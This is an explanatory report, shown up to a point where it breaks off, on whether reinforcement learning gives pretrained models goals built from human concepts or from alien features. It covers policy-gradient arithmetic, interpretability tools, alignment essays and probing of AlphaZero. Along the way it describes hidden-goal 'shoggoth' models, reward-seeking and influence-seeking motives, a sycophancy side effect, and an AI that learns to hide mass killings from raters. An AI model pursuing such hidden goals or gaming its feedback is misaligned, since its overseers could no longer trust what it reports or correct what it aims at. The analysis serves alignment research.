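# Human concepts or alien features: what reinforcement learning builds goals from in pretrained models

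## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by reward. The program acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Engineers have applied RL to two very different kinds of learner.

A *self-taught program* starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and sees no human examples. The best-known one is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go. A program that learns Go this way has only the rules and the result of each game to learn from. If it develops something like a concept of territory, it does so through play, and that concept may not match the one Go players use.

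By the time RL begins, a language model has learned to predict human writing and, in doing so, has formed internal representations of honesty, winning, approval, revenge and much else. When RL then gives the model something like a goal, that goal may be made of concepts people already have, or it may be something nobody has a word for. Researchers disagree about which happens. The answer affects whether anyone can inspect a trained model and see what it pursues. It has less bearing on whether the goal is good, since people have words for many bad goals.

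### From pretraining to reinforcement

*Pretraining* is the first phase. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Doing this well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the multiplication algorithm, and that continuing a story about two office rivals requires some model of what each rival wants. The paper calls the characters a model learns to simulate in this way *personas*. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which will continue any text and can passably imitate a helpful assistant if the text so far looks like a transcript of one.

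*Post-training* covers all training after pretraining, whether from example answers, people's ratings or rewards. The RL part runs in a loop. The model generates several answers to a prompt, drawing each at random according to its own probabilities. A *grader*, which may be a person, a second model or a program that checks the result, scores every answer. An update then changes the weights to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and partly for that reason Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the process as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution.

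### Four answers and one formula

Suppose a base model, given a sum to do, produces a confident wrong answer half the time, rambles 30% of the time, gets the sum right 15% of the time and tells a joke 5% of the time. The grader pays 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Let each kind of answer *i* have a score θᵢ inside the model, where a higher score means a higher probability pᵢ (pᵢ is proportional to e to the power θᵢ). The policy-gradient update, the basic step behind most RL on language models, is then

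Δθᵢ = η · pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, r̄ is the average reward the model currently earns, and η sets the size of the step. The term in brackets is the answer's *advantage*, or how much better than average it is. An answer moves in proportion to its advantage multiplied by how often the model already gives it. In the example r̄ is 0.15, so the right answer gets a push of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 and the confident wrong one gets 0.50 × (−0.15) = −0.075. With η = 4, the probabilities change as follows.

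| Kind of answer | Reward | Base model | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 50% | 40% | 23% | 8% |
| Rambling | 0 | 30% | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| Right | 1 | 15% | 27% | 54% | 83% |
| Joke | 0 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The joke's probability rises from 5.0% to 5.3% on the first update, even though the joke received no reward. The model told it so rarely that the update had little direct effect on it, and it gained some of the probability that the two common failures lost.

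If the right answer starts at 0.01% instead of 15%, the first update adds only 0.0004 to its score instead of 0.51, which is almost no change. Rare answers are even harder to learn in real training, which uses a handful of sampled answers rather than exact probabilities. With eight answers to a prompt, an answer at 15% appears at least once in 73% of groups, while an answer at 0.01% appears in about one group in 1,250. When a group contains no right answer, every answer scores zero, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that group.

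Clay and colleagues ran more or less this experiment. They rewarded several small models from Alibaba's Qwen family for producing, word for word, the film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. Qwen2-7B went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B produced it in none of 10,000 samples before training, and its rate stayed at zero.

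How close to zero a behavior's starting probability can be before RL fails to learn it depends on the training budget. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. When the puzzles showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 RL runs learned it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs in the 1-in-232 case did. The expected number of groups of attempts with at least one winning use of the hammer predicted success, and a run with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning the switch.

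Partial credit is another way past the barrier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition mathematics problem 4% of the time. Clay and colleagues raised this to 10% by rewarding correct final answers, and to 92% by also rewarding each of five intermediate steps. The model could already produce some of the steps separately, and RL combined them. However, the grader was custom-made for that one problem, and a version of the model that they had first trained away from the answer never reached it, even with partial credit. Researchers use the word *elicitation* for training that brings out an ability the base model already had, as opposed to creating one, and this result shows that the two can be hard to distinguish.

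RL can also strengthen more than the behaviour that won, which the example with four answers doesn't show. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. RL had reinforced the general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives the general rule for such side effects, borrowed from evolutionary biology. For any trait of the answers themselves, the change in its average level after an update equals the covariance between how much of the trait each answer has and the factor by which the update multiplied that answer's probability. A trait that happens to accompany success therefore rises even if nobody meant to reward it, though no trait can rise unless some answers display it.

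They tested this on a small Qwen model with arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

### Concepts, features and learned objectives

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a *concept* as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and that one learner can pass to another. Someone who has grasped "beak", for example, can use it to recognize birds they have never seen before. The definition does not require that a human had the concept first. Schut and colleagues treat human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, and they focus on the part that only the machine has.

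As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A *feature* is a direction in the space of these lists that responds to one kind of thing, such as French text or flattery. An *alien feature* is one that matches no concept people have, though they may or may not be able to learn it as a new concept.

In this report, a *learned objective* is whatever a trained system actually pursues, whether or not its reward was meant to encourage it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, distinguishes the objective that training selects for from the one such a system uses, and argues that only the second affects what the system does once training ends. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay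 on the same problem, treats a motivation as any pattern in a network that favours actions expected to bring about some X, where X can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. On that account, ascribing a motivation to a network is a way of predicting its behaviour and doesn't imply that some part of the network represents a goal.

### Four instruments

A *linear probe* is the simplest way to look for a concept inside a network. The researcher collects the network's internal activity on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fits a set of weights so that a weighted sum of the activity separates the two. If this works on new examples, the activity contains the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct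 relied on most with the features to which the model's own true-or-false output was most sensitive. The overlap was about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes middle-layer activity in a vision model that affected the model's object count, although probes could barely read the count from it. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, because a different kind of probe may find it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. For alien features, the most important limit is that probes need labels, so they can only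 find concepts people have already named. Many successful probes would show that human concepts are present, but not whether the model has other features too.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels, so in principle it can find features nobody was looking for. It is a second, small network that converts the activity at one layer into a much longer list of candidate features (16,384 in the one Tiwari and colleagues used), allows only a few to be active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up those few directions. Researchers look at which texts activate each feature to name it. The rebuilding is imperfect (the normalised error was 0.21 in the Gemma case), and researchers can't see anything in the part it misses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists duplicated features and features that change when researchers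 retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. So a feature with no obvious name might be alien or an artefact of the autoencoder.

Comparing a model before and after RL is difficult with separately trained autoencoders because they number their features arbitrarily, so feature 4,000 in one is unrelated to feature 4,000 in the other. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a single autoencoder on pooled activity from the base model and every later checkpoint. The other solution is a *crosscoder*, which learns one list of features for two or more models together and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature has a sizeable direction in both models, they share it. If its direction is close to zero in the base model, post-training may have created the feature, but the pressure to keep few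 features active can also make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model.

*Steering* tests what a feature causes by adding its direction, multiplied by some dose, to the network's activity while it runs. Marks and colleagues describe features that respond to human sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in ordinary text and that bring out the same behaviour in an AI assistant when added. The opposite operation, *ablation*, subtracts a feature. Steering shows what a direction can do to behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in normal use, and the effect should be compared with that of a random direction. A null result is also hard to interpret. Du and colleagues found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal badly hurt a model's mathematics, yet adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gains from RL.

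### Three questions that run together

People who ask whether RL gives a language model human goals or alien ones are usually asking whether the model's features are human ones, whether RL built the goal out of those features, and whether it built the goal out of the right one. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, but people cite evidence on the first as if it settled the other two.

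Developers hope the answer to all three questions is yes. A coding assistant would then have a representation of helping the person who asked, that representation would drive its behaviour, and the assistant would keep helping in situations that training never covered.

Unfamiliar features do not by themselves make a goal bad. Schut and colleagues mention medical systems that could diagnose more accurately than human experts. Such a system might rely on signs that no doctor has learned to see and still aim at the correct diagnosis. A self-taught Go program may pursue the ordinary goal of winning by strange means.

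The features can also be familiar while the goal comes from somewhere else. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. The model might acquire a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona is holding the user's attention best. Each persona is human-like and none of them wants engagement, so someone who studied the personas one at a time would miss the drive, which is in the switching mechanism. A more extreme possibility is what they call the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional monster, in which the underlying network has inscrutable aims of its own and merely wears the assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues doubt the strong versions of this view, but they caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that RL creates, in which case current tools will mostly find the inherited ones.

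The remaining case is a goal that is wrong even though it is built entirely from human concepts and interpreters could read it without difficulty. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, which were in the model's training data. Marks and colleagues also report on work with GPT-4o, in which narrow training on bad behaviour strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. A model that learned "what gets approved" instead of "what is good" would be another example.

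Reward alone often cannot separate the right human concept from a wrong one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a set of small simulations by an AI safety research group, includes two motives, doing the task to help the user and doing it for the reward, that produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. Both earn the same reward, so their advantages are equal, and the only difference left in the formula above is how probable each motive was to begin with. The motive that started out more common grew faster, and its lead widened for as long as training went on. The success rate during training looked the same whichever motive was becoming dominant. Geodesic says that these simulations prove nothing about real models, but the ambiguity is not unique to them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three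 kinds of system that could all earn the maximum from one flawed reward: one that seeks the reward itself, one that performs well in order to gain influence for some later purpose, and one that runs on a patchwork of narrow motives.

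## 2009 to 2021: predictions about whether machines would share human concepts and values

People argued about whether machines would share human concepts and values long before trained models could do much to settle the question. The arguments researchers still cite come mainly from two writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2009 that pursuing a goal that didn't match human values in detail would lose nearly everything of worth. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2020 and 2021 that many kinds of learner would arrive at human concepts on their own, and that this might make a good goal easier to reach. Their essays are conversational and leave some premises unstated.

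### Fragile value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.) He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it would come about only if whatever builds it wants variety and experience, and wanting those things is itself a human value.

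He supports this with three imagined minds. One has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the feelings people want but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no subjective experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

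The argument needs three premises:

1. Human value has many dimensions, and losing certain single ones ruins the whole.
2. A powerful agent does not protect things that its goal leaves out.
3. Capable minds do not acquire the missing dimensions just by being capable.

Yudkowsky tests the third premise with boredom. He argues that successful minds need not dislike repetition. Any agent has to explore, but an efficient one explores only as much as is useful and then repeats the best option it has found. He sees wanting novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity of human evolution. This seems right for an agent with an arbitrary goal, but it is less clear for a system that first learns to predict human writing, since such a system will at least represent boredom, though that does not mean it gets bored.

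The first premise depends on how the dimensions combine. Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between novelty *x* and pleasure *y*, and its goal includes only pleasure, so it sets *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. If the true value is the product *xy*, the result is worth 0, whereas an even split would be worth 0.25. If the true value is the sum *x* + *y*, the agent loses nothing. Yudkowsky's argument needs the product-like case for some dimensions. He says that not every omission is fatal, and nobody has shown how many are.

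Adding a foreign goal is also much less harmful than leaving out a human value. *On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises *U* + *W*, where *U* is the full set of human values and *W* is something else. If *W* can never be worth more than one unit, the agent gives up at most one unit of *U*, because it would never accept a larger loss for a gain that small. One reader of that essay added that the world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone maximising it, so an omitted value might survive as a by-product. This would preserve only things that the stated goal happens to require.

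The same reasoning can apply between people, whose values also differ. If extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal destroys everything, then extreme optimisation of my neighbour's values should destroy most of what I care about. Anyone who would trust the neighbour but not a machine with a close copy of human values needs a reason to treat them differently.

### Concepts that survive at a distance

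Yudkowsky's argument is about goals, whereas Wentworth asked why different minds should form the same concepts at all. His answer, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that most of the detail in any physical system doesn't affect things far away from it. He proposed that a small summary captures nearly everything that does, and that many kinds of learner will find the same summary.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) uses balls bouncing in a box as an example, and a litre of helium works the same way. It holds about 2.5 × 10²² atoms, and an exact description needs six numbers per atom, three for position and three for velocity. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about an atom's position and velocity, so an observer's knowledge of the individual atoms becomes useless within moments. The collisions leave only the number of atoms, their total energy *E* and the volume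 *V* of the box unchanged. The pressure on the walls is 2*E*/3*V*, so anyone outside the box can predict it from these quantities alone.

In symbols, let *X* be the full state of a system, *f*(*X*) a summary of it, and *Y* the state of something far away. The summary is a good abstraction if

P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

that is, if knowing every detail predicts *Y* no better than knowing the summary does. The abstraction is natural if *f*(*X*) is far smaller than *X* and keeps working for almost any choice of *Y*. "Tree" is a candidate, because it leaves out the position of each molecule and the pattern of the bark and keeps what one tree has in common with trees elsewhere.

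Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems have such summaries, that the summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners converge on them. In 2021, he said that nobody had the tools to test any of these claims. He hoped to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that could identify them in any environment.

The gas is a favourable case, since physicists already knew the conserved quantities. Even then, somebody has to decide which details to ignore, and an observer who also tracked air currents in the box would predict a little better. If the gains from extra detail shrink gradually, two learners could reasonably stop at different summaries. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader said that useful abstractions certainly exist, but that the benefits for alignment require them to be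 unique, and that people with nearly identical brains don't always agree on theirs. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the method, and the navigators had as much trouble understanding maps.

Wentworth answered that natural abstractions are discrete. A tribe on a warm island may have no concept of snow, but two people who both have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it, which is why a person can learn a new word from a handful of examples. This argument is stronger for snow than for justice because, as a third commenter pointed out, human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history, and a mind with a different history would have no particular reason to share them.

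Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023) restated the theory with proofs and found that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume for a while that his theorems implied small summaries, but he conceded that this might not be true in general.

Another point in those comments was that a system trained on English captions or text has an incentive to learn English concepts, whether or not they are natural, because they help it predict the words. Finding a human concept in a language model is therefore weak evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, and a self-taught program provides a cleaner test.

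### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (2020) applies the hypothesis to values. Wentworth imagines simulating every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values, but nobody could use those values as a goal without knowing which part of the simulation represents them. Trees would also be hard to locate in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict do have a neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a network with limited capacity has to use summaries, and "tree" is the natural one. He argues that "human" should be natural too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

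The next step is what this report calls post-training. Developers collect feedback about what people want, but the feedback is always a proxy, because it records what raters noticed and approved of. A learner that starts from a pretrained network can fit this feedback either by using the model of human values it already has or by modeling how the feedback was produced and optimizing for that. If the data are too noisy to distinguish the two, the learner may use its model of human values because it is already there. Wentworth described this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

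He also warned that the feedback must be good enough to lead the learner to human values but too poor to reveal the process that generated it, and that such feedback may not exist. A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a learner weighs two hypotheses, that ratings track what is good and that they track what raters approve of, and initially favours the first by 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the two conflict in one case out of 100, and that in those cases the rating matches approval 90% of the time, while the "good" hypothesis predicts 10%. Each conflict then shifts the odds towards approval by a typical factor of 5.8, so approval becomes the more likely hypothesis after about four conflicts, or 400 ratings. If the ratings in those cases match approval only 55% of the time (against a predicted 45%), it takes about 34,000 ratings. Neural networks don't do exact Bayesian inference,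 but the calculation suggests that more feedback, and more consistent feedback, can make this problem worse.

Wentworth put the chance of this step at 10 to 20%, given that the representation exists, and the chance of the whole path at about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run. He most expected to end up with a system that only appeared to work, because developers would try things and keep whatever seemed to behave well, without a way to detect the difference. If the path succeeded, though, he thought it would give the best possible result, since the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values.

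He has since narrowed the premise to the claim that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He has given that claim a probability of at least 85%, but he is less certain that the values themselves are natural. Even if they are not, a language model might represent them because human writing is full of people judging one another.

### The pointers problem

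*The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why, even if a system has the right concept, aiming at it is a separate difficulty. People care about things like other people's happiness, almost none of which they observe directly. These things are variables in a person's model of the world, which the person infers from what they see and hear and sometimes gets wrong. People also want the real thing, not just the belief that they have it. Wentworth concludes that an AI cannot begin to serve someone's values until it has some way of matching the variables in that person's model to things in the world, or in its own model. Some variables have no match, such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person may care about even though ghosts don't exist.

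His main example is an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The pictures mostly don't show it, so people rank that world about as high as the others. They rank it low when a mass grave does appear, usually in a news photograph, so the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news. If *u* is what the person values, the rankings measure only E[*u* | pictures], the person's estimate of *u* from the pictures. The AI can raise that estimate by improving the world or by changing what the pictures show.

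Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this. They can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions won't make sense within their understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have made sense to premodern people. The AI also can't infer everything people value from their behaviour, because people care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

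This leaves the AI in what Wentworth calls a bind. If it uses the human's model of the world, it may be wrong, and if it uses a better one, the things the human cares about may not be defined in it. Pretraining eases this problem somewhat, because a language model already represents how people see the world. But it doesn't help with the genocide example, where the AI could understand what a mass grave is and still maximise the ranking. Critics of the essay have complained that it conflates two problems: whether the AI has a counterpart of the human concept, and whether anyone can build a training signal that picks out that counterpart, as reinforcement learning requires.

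### Choosing a goal from what a system knows

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) asked whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once did. Barnett said MIRI had never predicted that AIs would fail to understand human values. He took their prediction to be that people would struggle to obtain a function they could use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI that understands human values doesn't by itself provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, at about the level of an average person.

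Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he could hardly see why this mattered unless he had once claimed that understanding ethics was the hard part. I think both have a point. Many people didn't expect that by 2023 we would have a function that judges ordinary cases as well as an average person. But a strong optimiser looks for the highest-scoring outcome, which is likely to be an extreme one where the function has never been checked, and doing well on ordinary cases doesn't show that the function would judge that outcome correctly.

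A 2024 proposal called *goals selected from learned knowledge* would use this kind of understanding directly. Developers would let a system learn in whatever way works best, stop it, find its representation of the goal they want, and make that its goal. The analogy is teaching an alien what kindness means. Showing it examples might teach it a similar but wrong concept, such as charity with a negative connotation. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and tell it that was what you meant.

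The proposal covers three methods. Steve Byrnes suggested resetting the weights of an RL agent's critic, the part that estimates how good a situation is, to favour a chosen representation. Wentworth suggested finding the search process inside a trained network, if there is one, and redirecting it. The simplest method is to tell a language-model agent its goal in words. Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains models on written principles, does not qualify because it still applies the principles through RL.

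Each method depends on finding the right representation and stopping the system in time. The representation's effective meaning may also change if any part of the network keeps learning. The proposal therefore favours modest goals, such as doing what the developers mean and checking with them, over a full account of human flourishing.

The strongest objection is that RL on a pretrained model may already be selection, since it mostly strengthens what the model can already do. The difference would then be that a developer who points at a representation has at least chosen it. With reward alone, if several motives are equally rewarded, the one the model ends up with depends on which was most common at the start.

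### Do networks converge?

Wentworth's claim that different learners arrive at the same concepts has a large empirical counterpart in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that as networks grow and take on more tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. It gives three reasons: fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

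They also have a derivation for an idealised world. Take a learner that must tell which observations tend to occur together. Its best representation makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

which is how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images and for text, and so are the similarities. The authors found some support in colours, whose arrangement in human perception roughly reappears both in word statistics and in image statistics. The assumption fails as soon as one medium leaves something out, and Huh and colleagues give the example of a picture that is supposed to express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

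The test for convergence used captioned images and measured how much each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, the numbers used in later replications. So the models agree more than chance would predict, but most of the neighbours still differ.

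Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Wide networks look similar even when they are unrelated, and searching more layers for the best match raises the score further. They shuffled the pairs to estimate how much similarity arises by chance, and corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on the distances between them.

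Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction can itself remove a trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend with language-model size kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) locates the convergence in relations between items rather than in geometry. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that agreement between models does not establish a single reality behind them, since the models could share spurious correlations.

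The evidence about human concepts is even more indirect, because most of these comparisons are between networks that learned from photographs and text made by people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Further training can also make a model's representations less like those of other models. CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, aligned well with language models, but less well after additional training to classify images. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

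### Where alien concepts would come from

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo sorts concepts by how likely they are to stay human and describes three pressures toward alien ones. The world can be divided up in many ways, and people's choices reflect their own needs. Better concepts than ours may exist for a given task. The truth about the world may also be strange, so that a more accurate model would look less like ours. The need to limit computation partly offsets these pressures, since nobody computes a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics, but a more advanced concept can also reduce the computation needed to solve a problem.

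Del Rivo expects everyday perceptual concepts to survive, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs reliably than by the features people use. In physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their concepts, and a system that surpassed them would probably do the same. Concepts that people invent for a purpose are the least constrained. "Pawn" exists because somebody invented chess, and an advanced system would invent its own concepts in areas that people have never thought about.

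This division seems to me more useful than a single answer about "human" or "alien" minds, though Del Rivo argues for it from examples rather than measurements. It also exposes a risk in choosing goals from learned concepts. Del Rivo describes an agent with a sound safety goal that revises its picture of the world until it no longer believes in human beings as a category, which would leave its goal referring to nothing.

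### What the views predict

None of these authors wrote a forecast for AlphaZero or for a language model after RL. The predictions below follow from their arguments.

| View | Self-taught game program | Language model after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile value | It plays to win and keeps no human taste, such as a liking for elegant play, unless that helps it win | Its goal can consist of familiar concepts and still omit something vital, which shows under strong optimisation |
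| Natural abstraction | It rediscovers human concepts that summarise what matters later in the game | It shares human concepts, and would share many of them without human text |
| Alignment by default | No prediction, since it has no model of human values to use | It aims at human values if feedback is noisy enough, and at the rating process if not |
| Pointers problem | Little difficulty, because the rules define winning | It can have the right concept and aim at something else |
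| Goals selected from learned knowledge | Developers could choose only from concepts it formed in play | Developers can choose a familiar concept, if they can find it and it stays put |
| Platonic representation | No prediction, since it performs one narrow task | Its concepts come to resemble those of other large, general models |
| Del Rivo | It forms specialised concepts that people lack | Its everyday concepts stay human, while those in mathematics and science may not |

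Evidence from game programs can only partly distinguish Wentworth's hypothesis from Del Rivo's view, because a chess program could rediscover king safety and also have concepts that no player has named. It would matter what share of its concepts were of each kind and whether it relied heavily on the unfamiliar ones. The two views mostly agree that language models will have human concepts, but they disagree about what training leads the models to pursue.

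## 2016 to 2022: human chess concepts inside a self-taught program

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, to imitate people, using 100,000 games by strong amateurs according to Quanta Magazine (2017). It then improved the program by RL in games against itself. Even AlphaGo's famous Move 37 came from a program that had started with human play. Language models are also trained first by imitation and then with rewards.

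In 2017 DeepMind removed the imitation stage. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, and after three days of playing itself it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, so the self-taught program had not learned a close copy of human play. AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, was a good place to look for what such a program did share with people, because programmers had already written a lot of human chess knowledge as code.

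### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and returns a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A tree search then improves on these move probabilities. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves with a high estimated value, a high network probability and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the estimate into every move along the path. In chess training the program ran 800 simulations per move. The share of visits each move received gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the result *z* is −1, 0 or +1 according to the rules.

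The training loss, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give it, is

l = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Minimising (*z* − *v*)² moves the estimate *v* towards the actual result *z*, and minimising −**π**ᵀ log **p** moves the network's move probabilities **p** towards the search's probabilities **π**. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

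The loop works because the search plays much better than the network alone. AlphaGo Zero's network reached a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins three games in four.

Training the network to match the search's visit counts also avoids the problem of rare answers that limits RL on language models. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the search spends 160, 40 and 600 of its 800 visits on them, making the targets 20%, 5% and 75%. The loss changes each move's score in proportion to πᵢ − pᵢ, the target probability minus the network's, so the third move gets a push of 0.70. Under the policy-gradient formula, with a reward of 1 for that move and 0 for the others, the push would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The search must still visit the move for this to work, so training adds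 random noise to the network's proposals.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each type of game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that one trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Probing for 209 chess concepts

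Researchers had already found human-like concepts in networks trained on human writing and labelled pictures. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for them in a network trained without any human games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was a co-author.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. They used 209 concepts, counting separate versions for each side and each stage of the game. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written scores for features such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats and material (the total worth of the pieces), along with an overall evaluation. The researchers wrote the other 116 themselves, and most of these were more specific, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces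 at once, whether the opponent's queen can be captured, or whether a side has an isolated pawn.

They then trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saving copies of the network along the way. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to the 16,384 activations at each of the network's 20 layers in each saved copy. A penalty limited the probe to a small share of these activations, so that it couldn't compute a complicated concept by itself. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested them on 30,000 others. Because they used the same positions throughout, a change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

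The score for numerical concepts is *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. The score for yes-or-no concepts is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1 (90% accuracy becomes 0.8).

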